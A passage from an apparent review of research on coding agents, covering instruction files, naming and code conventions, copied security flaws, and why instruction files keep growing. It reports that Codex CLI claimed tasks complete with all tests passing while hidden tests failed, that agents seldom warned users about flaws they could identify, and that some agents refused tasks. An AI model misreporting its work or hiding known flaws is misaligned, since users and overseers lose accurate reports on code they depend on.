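The four agents' average success rate on the 138 tasks was 59.6% with no file, 57.8% with a generated file and 62.0% with the developers' file. Neither kind of file changed the success rate significantly compared with having none, but the developers' files beat the generated ones by more than chance would easily explain. On SWE-bench Lite, the success rate was half a percentage point lower with generated files, a difference well within chance.

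The agents had not ignored the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. That comparison alone has the same weakness as the variable-name example, because files are more likely to mention uv in projects that already depend on it. But Gloaguen and colleagues also compared runs of the same tasks with and without an instruction file. Agents that had one ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the project's own tools more.

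Following these instructions accounts for much of the extra cost, because each additional test run or search adds a paid step. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the section on testing from the generated files, the average cost of a task for GPT-5.2 fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on the new tasks, with no significant change in success.

Gloaguen and colleagues also found that project overviews, which agents include in most of the instruction files they generate, didn't help agents reach the files they needed to change any sooner. The likely reason is that the overviews repeated the project's other documentation. To check this, the researchers deleted the READMEs, example code and documentation folders and ran three of the agents again. Generated files then raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the files developers had written. So an instruction file helps if it contains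 something the agent can't easily find elsewhere, and there may be little of that in a well-documented project.

Khatri's study suggests a second reason. It compared agents that had no file, agents that had the whole AGENTS.md in their prompt, and agents that could look things up in a set of short reference pages. Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs, respectively, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. Khatri then examined the runs that had narrowly failed. In one, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. In another, the agent had evidently learned the relevant rule from the code but connected the check wrongly. A general guide to the project would not have prevented either mistake. Khatri reran two of these near-misses with the projects' real files, and in 36 runs the file never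 turned a failing task into a passing one.

With only 17 tasks, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Khatri estimates that a study of this size would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. The examination of failures is more useful because it gives a reason to expect the effect to be small.

### Faster and costlier at the same time

Lulla and colleagues measured the agent's effort, not whether its code was correct, so their results don't contradict the findings above about success. The median run took 70 seconds with an AGENTS.md and 99 seconds without one. They inspected 50 of the agent's results by hand, but only to check that it had made a genuine attempt.

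The token saving applies only to output tokens, the text the model writes. These are a tiny share of the total because the model rereads its whole context at each step. The median total rose slightly, from about 224,000 to 227,000 tokens, so an agent can write less and finish sooner while processing as much text as before. Gloaguen and colleagues measured cost in dollars, which depends on both the text the model reads and the text it writes.

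Khatri proposes that the efficiency results in both studies come from the mechanical effects of adding text to a prompt, not from any change in how well the agent works. That may explain part of a higher cost, but it doesn't explain why Lulla and colleagues found that runs ended sooner, since a longer prompt gives no reason to expect shorter runs.

The content of the file offers a better explanation, and the best example is in Khatri's own data. In one of the three projects, a compiler called opshin, the AGENTS.md warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per session on average. With the file in its prompt it did so 2.4 times, and with the reference pages 1.7 times, and its sessions were about 24% shorter. Khatri found this pattern only after the main analysis, in five tasks, and Codex showed no such reduction. But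 it makes sense that an agent that follows its file does more work when the instruction is "run the tests before you finish" and less when the file warns that the full tests are slow.

Lulla and colleagues also chose conditions in which a file had a good chance of saving time. They kept only projects whose AGENTS.md described the conventions, the architecture and the project itself, and only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files. They suspect that the files saved time because agents explored less. Gloaguen and colleagues' finding about overviews counts against that, and nobody has examined Lulla and colleagues' runs step by step to see where the time went. The choice of agent probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, because both teams ran Codex with closely related versions of GPT-5.2.

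### Random rules and prohibitions

Zhang and colleagues collected 679 rule files from GitHub, containing 25,532 rules, and ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) over 5,000 times to test what such rules do. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. They first ran the agent three times on each task without rules and kept 58 tasks that it solved once or twice, reasoning that rules can't make a visible difference to a task the agent always or never solves.

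On those 58 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with no rules and 63.8% of the time with either a set of best practices the researchers had written or three files drawn at random from the collection. The success rate was 58.6% with rules for the wrong kind of project, such as advice on web interfaces for a Python task, and 56.9% with popular rules whose sentences had been put in random order. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the content of a rule file hardly matters, because any text that looks like serious instructions makes the model work more carefully.

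A simpler reading is that none of the files did much. No single file differed significantly from having no rules. All seven kinds of file beat the baseline, but this is weaker evidence of a real benefit than it would be if the comparisons were independent. All seven use the same 58 runs without rules, so one unlucky batch would make every file look good. There is some sign that this happened. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks without rules three more times for their next experiment, the success rate was 60.3%. On a subset of 35 tasks, the agent did slightly better with no rules (68.6% to 74.3%) than with 18 expert rules (65.7%).

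Even if the whole gain is real, it is consistent with the other studies. An improvement from 50.0% to 63.8% on 58 tasks means eight more tasks solved. Out of the full set of 500, eight tasks are a gain of 1.6 percentage points, far too small for Gloaguen and colleagues or Khatri to have detected. The tasks where a file could change the outcome also differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for one agent and either always or never solved by the other.

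The title *Guardrails Beat Guidance* refers to what happened when Zhang and colleagues removed the 18 expert rules one at a time. They counted a change of more than five points as an effect. Removing three of the rules hurt, and all three were prohibitions: don't refactor unrelated code, don't install new dependencies, and don't modify unrelated files. Removing four others helped, and all four were positive directions, such as "follow the existing code style" and "handle edge cases". The other 11 rules made little difference. Zhang and colleagues argue that directions distract a capable agent because it already knows how to write code, while a prohibition affects it only when it is about to make a mistake.

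The evidence for this idea is thin. The rule against refactoring added 20 points, but it is the only one of the 18 rules with a statistically significant effect, and it is no longer significant after correcting for the 18 tests. The pattern also disappears if the threshold for an effect is ten points instead of five. And when Zhang and colleagues applied each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent normally solved, the ban on new dependencies was among the most harmful, and the agent failed four of them. The kind of task matters too. SWE-bench rewards small fixes that pass a fixed set of tests, so a ban on extra work should help most there. A team that wants its agent to follow a house style would instead judge the rule "follow the existing code style" by whether the code matched that style.

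In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, agents broke rules that required something about as often as rules that forbade or limited something (23.8% versus 20.8% of the time), so disobedience doesn't seem to explain why directions do worse.

### When two rules in one file clash

An experiment from November 2026 shows that the content of an instruction file matters, since one badly chosen line can do a great deal of harm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word rules file for a fictional company that handles payments and health data. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source harness that ran a DeepSeek model. Each worked through small web applications, 20 for Claude Code and 12 for the others, in three steps per application. Dhuri then ran hidden tests, which had been written from the task text before the experiment.

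One rule in the file required a unique key with each request to "any handler that can be retried", with payment calls among its examples. A server that refuses to act twice on the same key will not charge a customer again when a payment request is resent after a lost connection. Another rule required agents to implement exactly what each task asked and nothing more, and the tasks did not mention keys. Dhuri had not intended the two rules to conflict and discovered the problem in the results.

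Three agents followed the task, and their scores on the hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI followed the instruction file's rule about keys and made parts of the applications reject any request without one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed on those parts, and Codex CLI's score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, while more than half of the hidden tests failed. Its own tests did pass, because it had written them to include the key.

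Codex's reading of the file is defensible, as Dhuri accepts. The file told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, which favours requiring the key. It also told them to keep that reading "consistent with the task" and not to invent scope, which favours leaving the key out. Dhuri acknowledges that the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's own reading. A company that really wanted keys everywhere would have ranked the four agents in the opposite order. Codex CLI was also the more literal agent in Xu and Wu's experiment. But Dhuri ran each combination of agent, application and file only once, so we can't tell how often Codex would make the same choice again.

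It is fairly clear that the file's rules caused the drop in Codex's scores. In a third condition, Dhuri gave Codex a file of about the same length with no checkable rules, and Codex passed every hidden test, so having a file in the context did no harm by itself. In all six applications where its score fell, Codex mentioned the requirement for a key in its messages, and in three of those messages it attributed the requirement to the repository's rules or instructions.

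The file's other rules had almost no chance to help, because agents without the file already did most of what the rules required. Among other things, the rules banned inexact arithmetic for money and unsafe database queries. Dhuri's checking programs flagged 31 suspicious lines across the work of agents with and without the file, and all 31 turned out to be false alarms. Agents also seldom attempted forbidden actions, with or without the file, and the attempts were too few to show whether the file made a difference. The line with the largest measurable effect in this experiment was one that most agents did not follow, and the agent that followed it most faithfully got the lowest score.

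## How names, comments and existing code steer agents without giving orders

Code seldom contains orders to an agent, but it still affects what the agent writes. A language model uses the tokens already in its context to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Any token in the context can shift these probabilities, whether it comes from a command, a comment or a function name.

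Source code is also repetitive. If nine functions in a file check their inputs the same way, a tenth usually will too, and a model trained on millions of such files will tend to continue the pattern. An agent may also reason that new code should match the old. Both lead to the same code, so it is hard to tell from the output which one happened.

### Four function names

A 2026 experiment tested how much a few function names can influence coding agents. The researchers asked agents to build a document management API, a program that other programs call to store and retrieve documents, and then to extend it twice. They varied the prefix on the first four function names across five conditions (secure_, safe_, energetic_, lazy_ and unsafe_) and added a control condition. A fresh agent carried out each of the three steps, with only the code carried over from earlier steps. The extension requests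 were identical in all conditions and gave no hint of the prefix. The researchers ran each of the six conditions three times, for a total of 18 runs and 54 tasks.

In all three secure_ runs, an agent added password fields and hashed the passwords with bcrypt, which scrambles them so that someone who steals the database can't easily read them. The tasks never mentioned logging in, and no agent did this in the other 15 runs. The secure_ code was more defensive in other ways too. In the safe_ runs, agents invented their own hierarchies of error types. In the energetic_ runs, they wrote background workers and used many more decorators, which wrap a function in extra behaviour. The prefixes changed what agents built, but cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a piece of code, stayed about the same.

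Agents also used the prefix in names they wrote themselves. One that found secure_create_user named its own new function secure_upload_document. This mostly stopped when an agent began a new, structurally different part of the program, except that energetic_ spread into the new part in two of its three runs.

The password result is stronger evidence than three runs per condition might suggest. If three of the 18 runs were going to include hashed passwords whatever the prefix, the chance that those three would all be the secure_ runs is 1 in 816. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers could have noticed any of many features that happened to line up with a prefix. But the word "secure" obviously suggests protecting passwords, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

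The size of the effect is much less certain. Three out of three is compatible with a true rate as low as about 30%, and two out of three is too little evidence to show that energetic_ spreads further than the other prefixes. The 54 tasks add little evidence because later steps in a run inherit the code from the first. All the runs also involved the same kind of program.

It is also unclear whether the names themselves carried the effect from one step to the next, because later agents also saw what earlier agents had written under those names. For example, if one agent had added password hashing, the next would still find hashed passwords to build on even if a developer had renamed every function.

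Other research suggests that function names affect models more than most other names in code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) replaced names with misleading ones and had models summarise the code. Replacing only the function's name damaged the summaries most, even though it appeared 1.11 times on average. The paper treats this as an association, because function names differ from other names in several ways. *NameTrap* (2026) studies the influence of names as a security risk, since names in unfinished code suggest what the missing parts should do and what those parts can trust.

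### Nearby code counts most

Zhu and colleagues found that their agents nearly always matched existing code when it was consistent. They also tested what agents do when it is inconsistent. Their small web application had three files that handled tasks and three that handled projects, and agents had to add a new function for tasks. The researchers studied six choices, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text. They first removed all six files to find out what agents preferred on their own. Four models from two companies chose the same option in 359 of 360 runs.

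The researchers then restored the files and rewrote some to use an alternative, which in five of the six choices was the option that agents didn't prefer. The table shows how often agents adopted the alternative.

| Files that used the alternative | Task files (project files unchanged) | Project files (task files unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

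In all 45 runs where the project files used a different ID format from the task files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the project files in its context. It discussed the conflict in 22 of those runs but still followed the task files. In tests on real open-source programs, changing only the code for a neighbouring resource also had no detectable effect.

The choice of task files that held the examples could matter more than the number of examples. With GPT-6 Sol, moving two examples to a different pair of task files raised adoption from none of 15 runs to all 15. For another choice, Sonnet followed a single example in 11 of 15 runs when it was in the file that lists tasks, but never followed two examples in the other task files. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no clear effect in the one case tested. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the listing file had so much influence. Perhaps it was because the new function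 also retrieved tasks, whereas the other two files created and updated them. If so, agents were copying the most similar code they could find, not the pattern with the most examples.

This only partly explains where the prefixes stopped. In Zhu and colleagues' study, task files contradicted the project files, but a new part of a program has no code of its own that could contradict the neighbouring code.

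### Copied security flaws

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents write 96 small web applications, each in its own folder beside up to five finished applications that the new one did not depend on. When the neighbouring applications had security flaws, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower on average than with no neighbours. When the neighbours were secure, it was 4.4 points higher. Code that is unrelated to the task can therefore influence an agent, though only slightly.

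The effect was far larger when agents had to work inside existing code. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places where five real C and C++ projects had once had a known memory error, removed the code there and asked agents to rewrite it from a short description. Each project came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere included the necessary safeguard. In one task, the safeguard was a check that data stayed within its allotted space. GPT-5.6 Sol read the similar code and followed it, including the check only if it was there.

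Across five agents, secure results were 35.4 percentage points less common when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%. These tasks had no neutral version, so the gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. Sun and colleagues also picked places that had a close match elsewhere in the project, so the figure applies when an agent has something to copy. The gap may be smaller for new code in general.

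Agents copied particular flaws rather than becoming careless in general. When the neighbouring web applications had only flaws that could not occur in the new application, the new application's security changed little and in no consistent direction. The secure_ prefix seems to have had a broader effect, since it affected code well beyond the functions that had it.

The agents usually knew enough to avoid the flaw. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, they identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. Asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similarly flawed code in 76.5% of cases. Explanations given afterwards don't prove the cause, but these are consistent with the controlled comparison. Unless asked to review their code, agents rarely warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in 11.8% of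 its flawed results and GPT-6 Astra in none.

*Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in older models that answered single prompts. The prompts had misleading comments or hints, or lacked necessary information. Fifteen models pointed out the problem between 12% and 57% of the time on their own, and between 46% and 81% when told to check for errors.

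A warning in the prompt helps, but it seems to make agents rely less on all the existing code, not just the bad parts. In the C and C++ tasks, telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap to 39–55 points, depending on the agent. A warning about bugs in existing code, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to 11–32. In the web applications, secure neighbours helped less when agents were warned about existing bugs than when they were told to follow the existing style.

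### What comments can add

A comment can supply information that the code lacks. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi, 2026) gives the example of a one-line method that sorts a list of words. The line is correct if capital letters should affect the order and a bug if they shouldn't, and a reader can learn which was intended only from a comment.

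Their experiment trained two families of model to repair faulty Java methods, with and without comments. Comments raised accuracy up to threefold when they were present in both training and testing, and those that explained how a method worked had the most influence. But a language model had written these comments from the fixed version of each method, to imitate a project with ideal documentation, so they gave a considerable hint by describing what the code should have done. In an ordinary repository, the person who documents a faulty method often has only the faulty version to work from.

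Wrong comments are harder to study than correct ones. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took comments that strong models had written for programming puzzles and put them at the start of weaker models' answers. Comments from correct solutions raised the weaker models' success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points, while comments from failed solutions made no reliable difference. Any harm would have been hard to detect, though, because the weaker models solved at most about 11% of those puzzles without any comment.

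Two other tests avoid this problem. When Pan and colleagues changed the algorithm's name or one key step in the correct comments, the whole gain disappeared. One model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 53.6% of the time without a comment, 70.8% with the correct comment and 48.2% with the altered one. In the other test, comments written for a different puzzle lowered success by 20.8 points, slightly more than random text did, which suggests that the models were following the comments' content.

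None of this directly shows how a coding agent treats a wrong comment in a repository. Vitale and colleagues used models trained for a single job. Pan and colleagues put the comments into the model's own answer, as if the model had written them, and it could not run its code to check them. An agent in a repository can read the surrounding code and run the tests, so it may discover that a comment is wrong.

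The most alarming result for agents comes from a funding application and is the least documented. *Emergent misalignment and memetic replication in multi agent codebases* (Eicher and Irgolič, 2026) reports that disruptive comments cut agents' bug-fixing performance by about 55% and led some agents to refuse the task. Agents that tried to delete the comments succeeded far less often than agents that left them alone. But the agents chose whether to delete the comments, so those that did may already have been struggling more, and deleting them was extra work in any case.

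### Influence that nobody can repeal

When existing code contradicts a written rule, agents usually follow the rule. But the code's influence can last longer, because a convention is present in every piece of code that follows it, and a maintainer can't remove it by deleting one line. Git records when each piece was added, but maintainers may never have decided to adopt the convention, in which case they have no decision to revoke.

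A team that wants to get rid of a convention has to rewrite the code that uses it, and a partial rewrite may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues found that agents used the new option only 49% of the time when two of the three task files had been converted. The agents usually preferred the old option to begin with, so a change toward the option they prefer would probably go faster.

Copying also renews the influence, because an agent that copies a flawed function leaves two for the next agent to find. In Sun and colleagues' web applications, the effect grew as the number of neighbours rose from one to five, at least when agents had been told to follow the existing style. They argue that the least careful contributor can set the standard that even the best agents reproduce. That prediction is reasonable, but they tested only one round of changes. The prefix experiment covered three rounds, and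 most of its prefixes didn't reach new parts of the program.

The researchers who ran the prefix experiment had earlier found some evidence over longer periods by comparing the names in successive versions of whole repositories. In OpenClaw, a project that agents largely wrote, the vocabulary changed by less than 1% over 600,000 lines of code, while in projects written by people it kept shifting. This fits the idea that early names persist because agents copy them, but the projects also differed in how long they took and how many people contributed, either of which could have affected the result.

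Eicher hopes to "enact a will onto my codebase" that will hold even when other people's agents work on it. Ryan Kidd, who recommended the project to a funder, warned that this may be less effective than methods aimed at the agents themselves. The evidence so far is closer to Kidd's view. Names and examples strongly affect similar code nearby, but their author can't control which examples an agent will copy or how far the pattern will spread.

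## Why instructions pile up and are seldom deleted

Few maintainers remove instructions from AGENTS.md, though doing so takes only a moment. *Agent READMEs* found that the median change to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median number of words deleted was below 15 for every type of file it studied. In a hand-checked sample of 100 changes, 66 added instructions and 19 removed some.

Official advice also favors adding instructions over deleting them. Anthropic tells users to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when they type the same correction they typed last session. It also recommends periodically reviewing for outdated lines, but no event prompts that review the way a repeated mistake prompts an addition.

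*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that instructions pile up because adding a line is always easy, but deleting one is risky once nobody remembers why it is there. Chakrabarti calls this buildup "catastrophic remembering", after catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on a new task loses what it learned on an old one.

### Why one line is hard to remove safely

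Testing instructions one at a time can't prove that a group of them is safe to delete, because two instructions may prevent the same mistake. Suppose an instruction file contains the lines "Never edit files in generated/" and "To change an API type, edit schema.yaml and run the generator." Both stop agents from making changes by hand that the generator will later overwrite. If a maintainer deletes only the first line and watches a few sessions, nothing goes wrong, because agents can still learn from the second which file to edit. Deleting only the second may look harmless too, but deleting both could bring the hand edits back.

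A file with n instructions has 2ⁿ subsets. In the worst case, a maintainer who doesn't know why any of the instructions are there would have to test every subset to find the smallest one that works as well as the full file. The median file in Chakrabarti's data has 39 lines, and therefore about 550 billion subsets. With a note that the generator overwrites these files, the maintainer could just check whether the project still uses the generator instead of testing subsets.

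Ordinary work gives maintainers few clues about which instructions to remove. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested three real outdated instructions on two models, in 732 runs. Two of the instructions sent agents to paths that no longer existed. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but they wasted work getting around the wrong path and left the instruction file unchanged. The third instruction had no effect because it gave an outdated location that no task needed. Correcting a line eliminated the wasted work, and deleting the line eliminated most of it, but a maintainer who saw only the finished tasks would have had no reason to change any of the three.

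Only someone who wants certainty needs to run all 2ⁿ tests. *SHarP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) got useful results from far fewer. It divided four harnesses into modules, such as tools and blocks of instructions, and ran each harness with one module missing at a time. It then removed the least useful modules in batches and checked the smaller versions on new tasks. One harness, OpenHands, had 27 modules and answered 29.44% of a set of general questions correctly. With 24 modules removed it answered 35.00%, and with all 27 removed, 14.44%. The 35.00% is the best score among several versions, so it is probably partly luck, and the tasks did not involve coding. Even so, much of that harness was evidently unnecessary for those questions.

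A test of this kind can't show whether a line is useful if the test tasks never use it. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, built a tool for Claude Code that removes one rule or skill at a time and replays saved tasks with and without it. The tool won't delete anything that went unused during the replay, because guidance for a situation that arises twice a year looks useless the rest of the time. In a trial on eight items, it reached the expected verdict on six, but on only two of the four that Giampieri had planted as a check. This safeguard is sensible, but it means the tool can never remove the least-used lines.

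### A model of a file that keeps growing

Chakrabarti's model follows each instruction from the commit that adds it. The instruction's age, a, is the number of commits to the file since then. Its deletion hazard, h(a), is the probability that a maintainer deletes it at age a if it has lasted that long. For a deletion to happen, the instruction must be unnecessary and someone must still be able to recover the reason for it. In the version that Chakrabarti fitted to data, this gives:

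h(a) = s · e^(−ba)

Here, s is the probability that the instruction is unnecessary, and e^(−ba) is the probability that its reason is still recoverable. The second probability starts at 1 and shrinks by the same fraction with every commit. The forgetting rate, b, determines that fraction.

The probability that an instruction survives to age a is the product of its chances of surviving each commit along the way:

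S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

If the hazard stayed constant, this product would eventually fall to zero. But a geometrically shrinking hazard soon becomes so small that the product levels off above zero, at a value written S∞. This is the share of instructions that nobody ever deletes. If maintainers add A instructions per commit, the expected size of the file after t commits is about

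A · S∞ · t

plus a roughly constant number of newer lines that maintainers have yet to delete. The file grows in proportion to t, without limit, even if the project's needs never change.

Chakrabarti's fitted values are s = 0.072 and b = 0.222. With this value of b, the chance of recovering the reason for an instruction halves every 3.1 commits. The chance that maintainers individually delete a surviving instruction is 5.8% at the first commit after it arrives, 3.0% at the fourth and 0.8% at the tenth. Multiplying the survival chances across all later commits gives S∞ = 0.745, so maintainers would never individually delete 74.5% of the instructions they write.

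A team that adds six instructions per commit will have written 300 after 50 commits, of which 6 × 0.745 × 50, or about 224, are permanent. The file also holds about seven newer instructions that someone will delete later. If the hazard had stayed at 5.8% regardless of age, the average instruction would have lasted about 17 commits and the file would have levelled off at a little over 100 instructions. In the model, the file therefore grows endlessly because the hazard falls as instructions age, not because it starts low.

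The 74.5% figure is less precise than it looks. It comes from fitting the curve to each repository separately and pooling the results, and the repositories differed widely. When Chakrabarti estimated a single trend across all of them, the hazard fell by only about 4% per commit, compared with about 20% from the separate fits. The slower decline would leave far fewer permanent lines, unless the hazard also started lower.

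### What happened to 247,694 instructions

The data come from the public histories of 1,867 repositories. Chakrabarti took the list of repositories from *Agent READMEs*, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently. A program split every version of each instruction file into single commands and matched them from one version to the next. In a hand-checked sample, all of its matches were correct, and it found 93.3% of the true matches.

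On average, the number of instructions in a file grew by 226% over its recorded life. That average owes a lot to a minority of files that grew very fast. The median file grew by only about 19%, and while 64.3% of the repositories whose files had changed gained instructions, 26.6% lost them. (Files that nobody edits after the first commit, which are common in companies, have no later commits and so never age in the model.)

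| What became of the instruction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the file when the record ended | 122,424 | 49.4% |
| Removed in a wholesale rewrite | 84,233 | 34.0% |
| Deleted in a smaller edit | 40,355 | 16.3% |
| Moved to another file | 682 | 0.3% |

A wholesale rewrite here means a commit that removes at least 75% of the instructions in a file that had at least five. Such rewrites account for 67.2% of all instruction disappearances. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12.

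The model excludes these rewrites. An instruction removed by a rewrite is tracked only up to that point, and its removal isn't counted as a deletion. The 74.5% is therefore the share of instructions that would survive line-by-line deletion if no rewrite ever happened. In the example, a rewrite at the 50th commit would remove at least three quarters of the file's roughly 231 lines, and nearly all of the removed lines would be ones classed as permanent in the model.

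An instruction that disappears was therefore most likely deleted in bulk, perhaps without being read. Chakrabarti assumes that maintainers don't judge lines individually during a rewrite, but did not measure this. In 30.6% of the rewrites the file ended up empty, which takes no line-by-line reading, but in 33.0% new text replaced at least half of the deleted text, which looks more like someone condensing the file.

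Chakrabarti also writes that instructions accumulate until agents "become non-functional", but the evidence for that is weak. Of the subject lines on 1,018 rewrite commits, 5.0% mentioned that the file was too long and none mentioned that the file had stopped working. McMillan's experiment found no loss of compliance in files of up to 500 lines.

Files start growing again after a rewrite. In 52 files with ten commits on record before and after, the median rewrite cut the file by 73.1%. Growth then rose from 2.8% to 4.8% per commit. Chakrabarti concludes that files regrow faster, but those percentages are of a much smaller file. Scaled to a file of 100 instructions, the median file gained about 21 in the ten commits before the rewrite and about 12 in the ten after.

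Some of the regrowth comes from maintainers re-adding instructions that the file once contained. Rewrites had removed 60% of these instructions. This is slightly below rewrites' share of all disappearances, so there is no evidence here that rewrites discard needed lines more often than smaller edits do.

### Whether forgetting is the cause

Chakrabarti infers that maintainers forget from the fact that instructions become less likely to be deleted as they age, and tests four other explanations against the same data. Nobody asked the maintainers what they remembered.

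| Other explanation | What it predicts | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions go out of date | Hazard rises with age | Hazard falls with age |
| The project moves on to other concerns | Hazard rises with age | Hazard falls, and authors delete their own lines 1.33 times as often as other people do |
| Poor instructions go early and good ones remain | Hazard falls, but along a different curve | The forgetting curve fits better |
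| Maintainers spread a fixed effort over more lines | Deletions per commit stay flat as the file grows | Deletions rise, though less than in proportion, and hazard falls with age even after adjusting for file size |

The first two explanations clearly do not account for the overall pattern, though many individual lines do go out of date or become unnecessary when a newer model arrives.

The third explanation, early weeding, is harder to dismiss. If half of all new lines are bad ideas that maintainers delete within a few commits, and the other half are sound, older lines will be deleted at a lower rate even if everyone's memory is perfect. Chakrabarti's main method strongly favours forgetting. On a measure where 1 is a perfect fit and anything below 0 is worse than assuming an average rate, forgetting scored 0.815 and early weeding scored −0.482. But a second method, reported in the appendix,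 put them much closer, at 0.658 and 0.543. Both fitted curves imply that files keep growing, but the remedy depends on which explanation is right, because writing down reasons would do less for a file that is long because most of its lines are good.

People may have deleted their own lines more often because they remembered why they wrote them, but the same finding would appear if they hesitated to remove a colleague's.

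### Older research on rules that accumulate

Chakrabarti borrowed the method from research on organisations, which studies how written rules are created, age and are abolished, and added the chance that someone can still recover the reason for a rule. In that research, however, Schulz's *Limits to bureaucratic growth* (1998) found that a large American research university produced new rules more slowly as the number of existing rules rose. Schulz argues that an organisation with many rules handles more situations by routine, so fewer situations seem new and in need of a rule.

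March, Schulz and Zhou later wrote a book on the rules of Stanford University from 1891 to 1987. *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (Vakkuri, 2002), a Finnish review of the book, reports that new rules outnumbered abolished ones, though growth was not exponential. A rule that had changed often was likely to change again. Rule-making bodies tended to regard their own rules as sensible, so there was less rule-making and revision during a regime than when the whole regime changed. Wholesale rewrites of instruction files somewhat resemble the increased revision that came with a change of regime.

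Steady growth isn't exponential either, so the Stanford result is compatible with Chakrabarti's model. Schulz's result is less compatible, because Chakrabarti's model assumes that additions never slow down. They hadn't slowed down in the repositories, where longer files received slightly more additions per commit than shorter ones. But the additions did become less original. Each time a file's number of versions doubled, the share of new lines that resembled nothing the file had ever contained fell by 5.9 percentage points. Maintainers may be running out of new subjects, as Schulz's explanation would predict, without yet writing less. The Stanford record covers 96 years, while instruction files have existed for only a few, so a slowdown could still come.

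### Writing the reason down

If forgetting is the problem, recording the reason for an instruction should help. Chakrabarti found a phrase such as "because" or "so that" in only 0.9% of instructions, while Zarzycki's census implies that about 26% of directives come with a reason. The gap probably reflects what each study counted, since a search for set phrases within a single clause misses a reason given in the next sentence. Files that had ever contained a phrase such as "because" were 33% less likely to be rewritten at any given point, after adjusting for size and age. But maintainers who explain their instructions may also be more likely to prune them, so the recorded reasons may not be the cause.

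Chakrabarti therefore ran an experiment, with language models as the maintainers. It used IFEval, a benchmark whose tasks have requirements that a program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs or no commas. Chakrabarti hid the requirements and gave the maintainer only a general description of the task. Each round then went as follows:

1. One model did the task using the current list of instructions.
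2. A program checked the result against two of the hidden requirements, chosen at random.
3. For each failure, the maintainer received a vague complaint, such as "the response's word count is off".
4. The maintainer, a fresh copy with no memory of earlier rounds, could add or delete instructions but not reword them.

In one condition, the maintainer attached a comment to each change, and later maintainers read it. The comment used a fixed format to record the failure that prompted the change, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would prove the guess wrong, and which guesses earlier maintainers had ruled out. The model doing the task never saw the comments.

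After 51 rounds in each of 184 such set-ups, the lists without comments were on average 211.3% longer than the benchmark's own instructions, while those with comments were 1.4% longer. Both kinds of list met 44.0% of the hidden requirements. Lists with generic comments from a fixed pool were 147.9% longer than the benchmark's.

These percentages correspond to 6.6 instructions without comments and 2.2 with them, compared with 2.2 in the benchmark. The 44.0% score is poor, since the benchmark's own instructions met 85.6% of the requirements. Recording reasons therefore brought the lists to the right length but did not give them the right content.

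Shorter trials of 15 rounds showed which parts of the comments mattered:

- Maintainers that read comments from unrelated tasks kept their lists just as short as those that read their own, but met 5.1 points fewer of the requirements. Any comments at all seem to restrain growth in that setting, while relevant ones help a maintainer keep the right lines.
- Free-form notes gave up 99.4% of the benefit. A casual "added because the build broke" may therefore do little good without some record of what happened afterwards.
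- Stronger models accumulated more. Without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with lists 1.7 times the benchmark's length and Claude Opus 5 with lists 6.7 times as long. Comments also shortened Opus's lists the most.

Unlike the requirements of a real repository, the hidden requirements in this experiment never changed, so no instruction could go out of date. The surplus lines were wrong guesses or duplicates. The experiment shows that recorded reasons help a maintainer remove failed attempts, but it did not test whether they help remove lines that were once correct.

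Chakrabarti ran a smaller test on 11 real files that had each been rewritten wholesale. One model read each project's history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a reason for every instruction. A second model then pruned the pre-rewrite file, with or without those reasons. A third model attempted 37 tasks from the projects' histories under each version, and two other models judged how well the results followed the instructions that had survived the rewrite.

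| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the projects' own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

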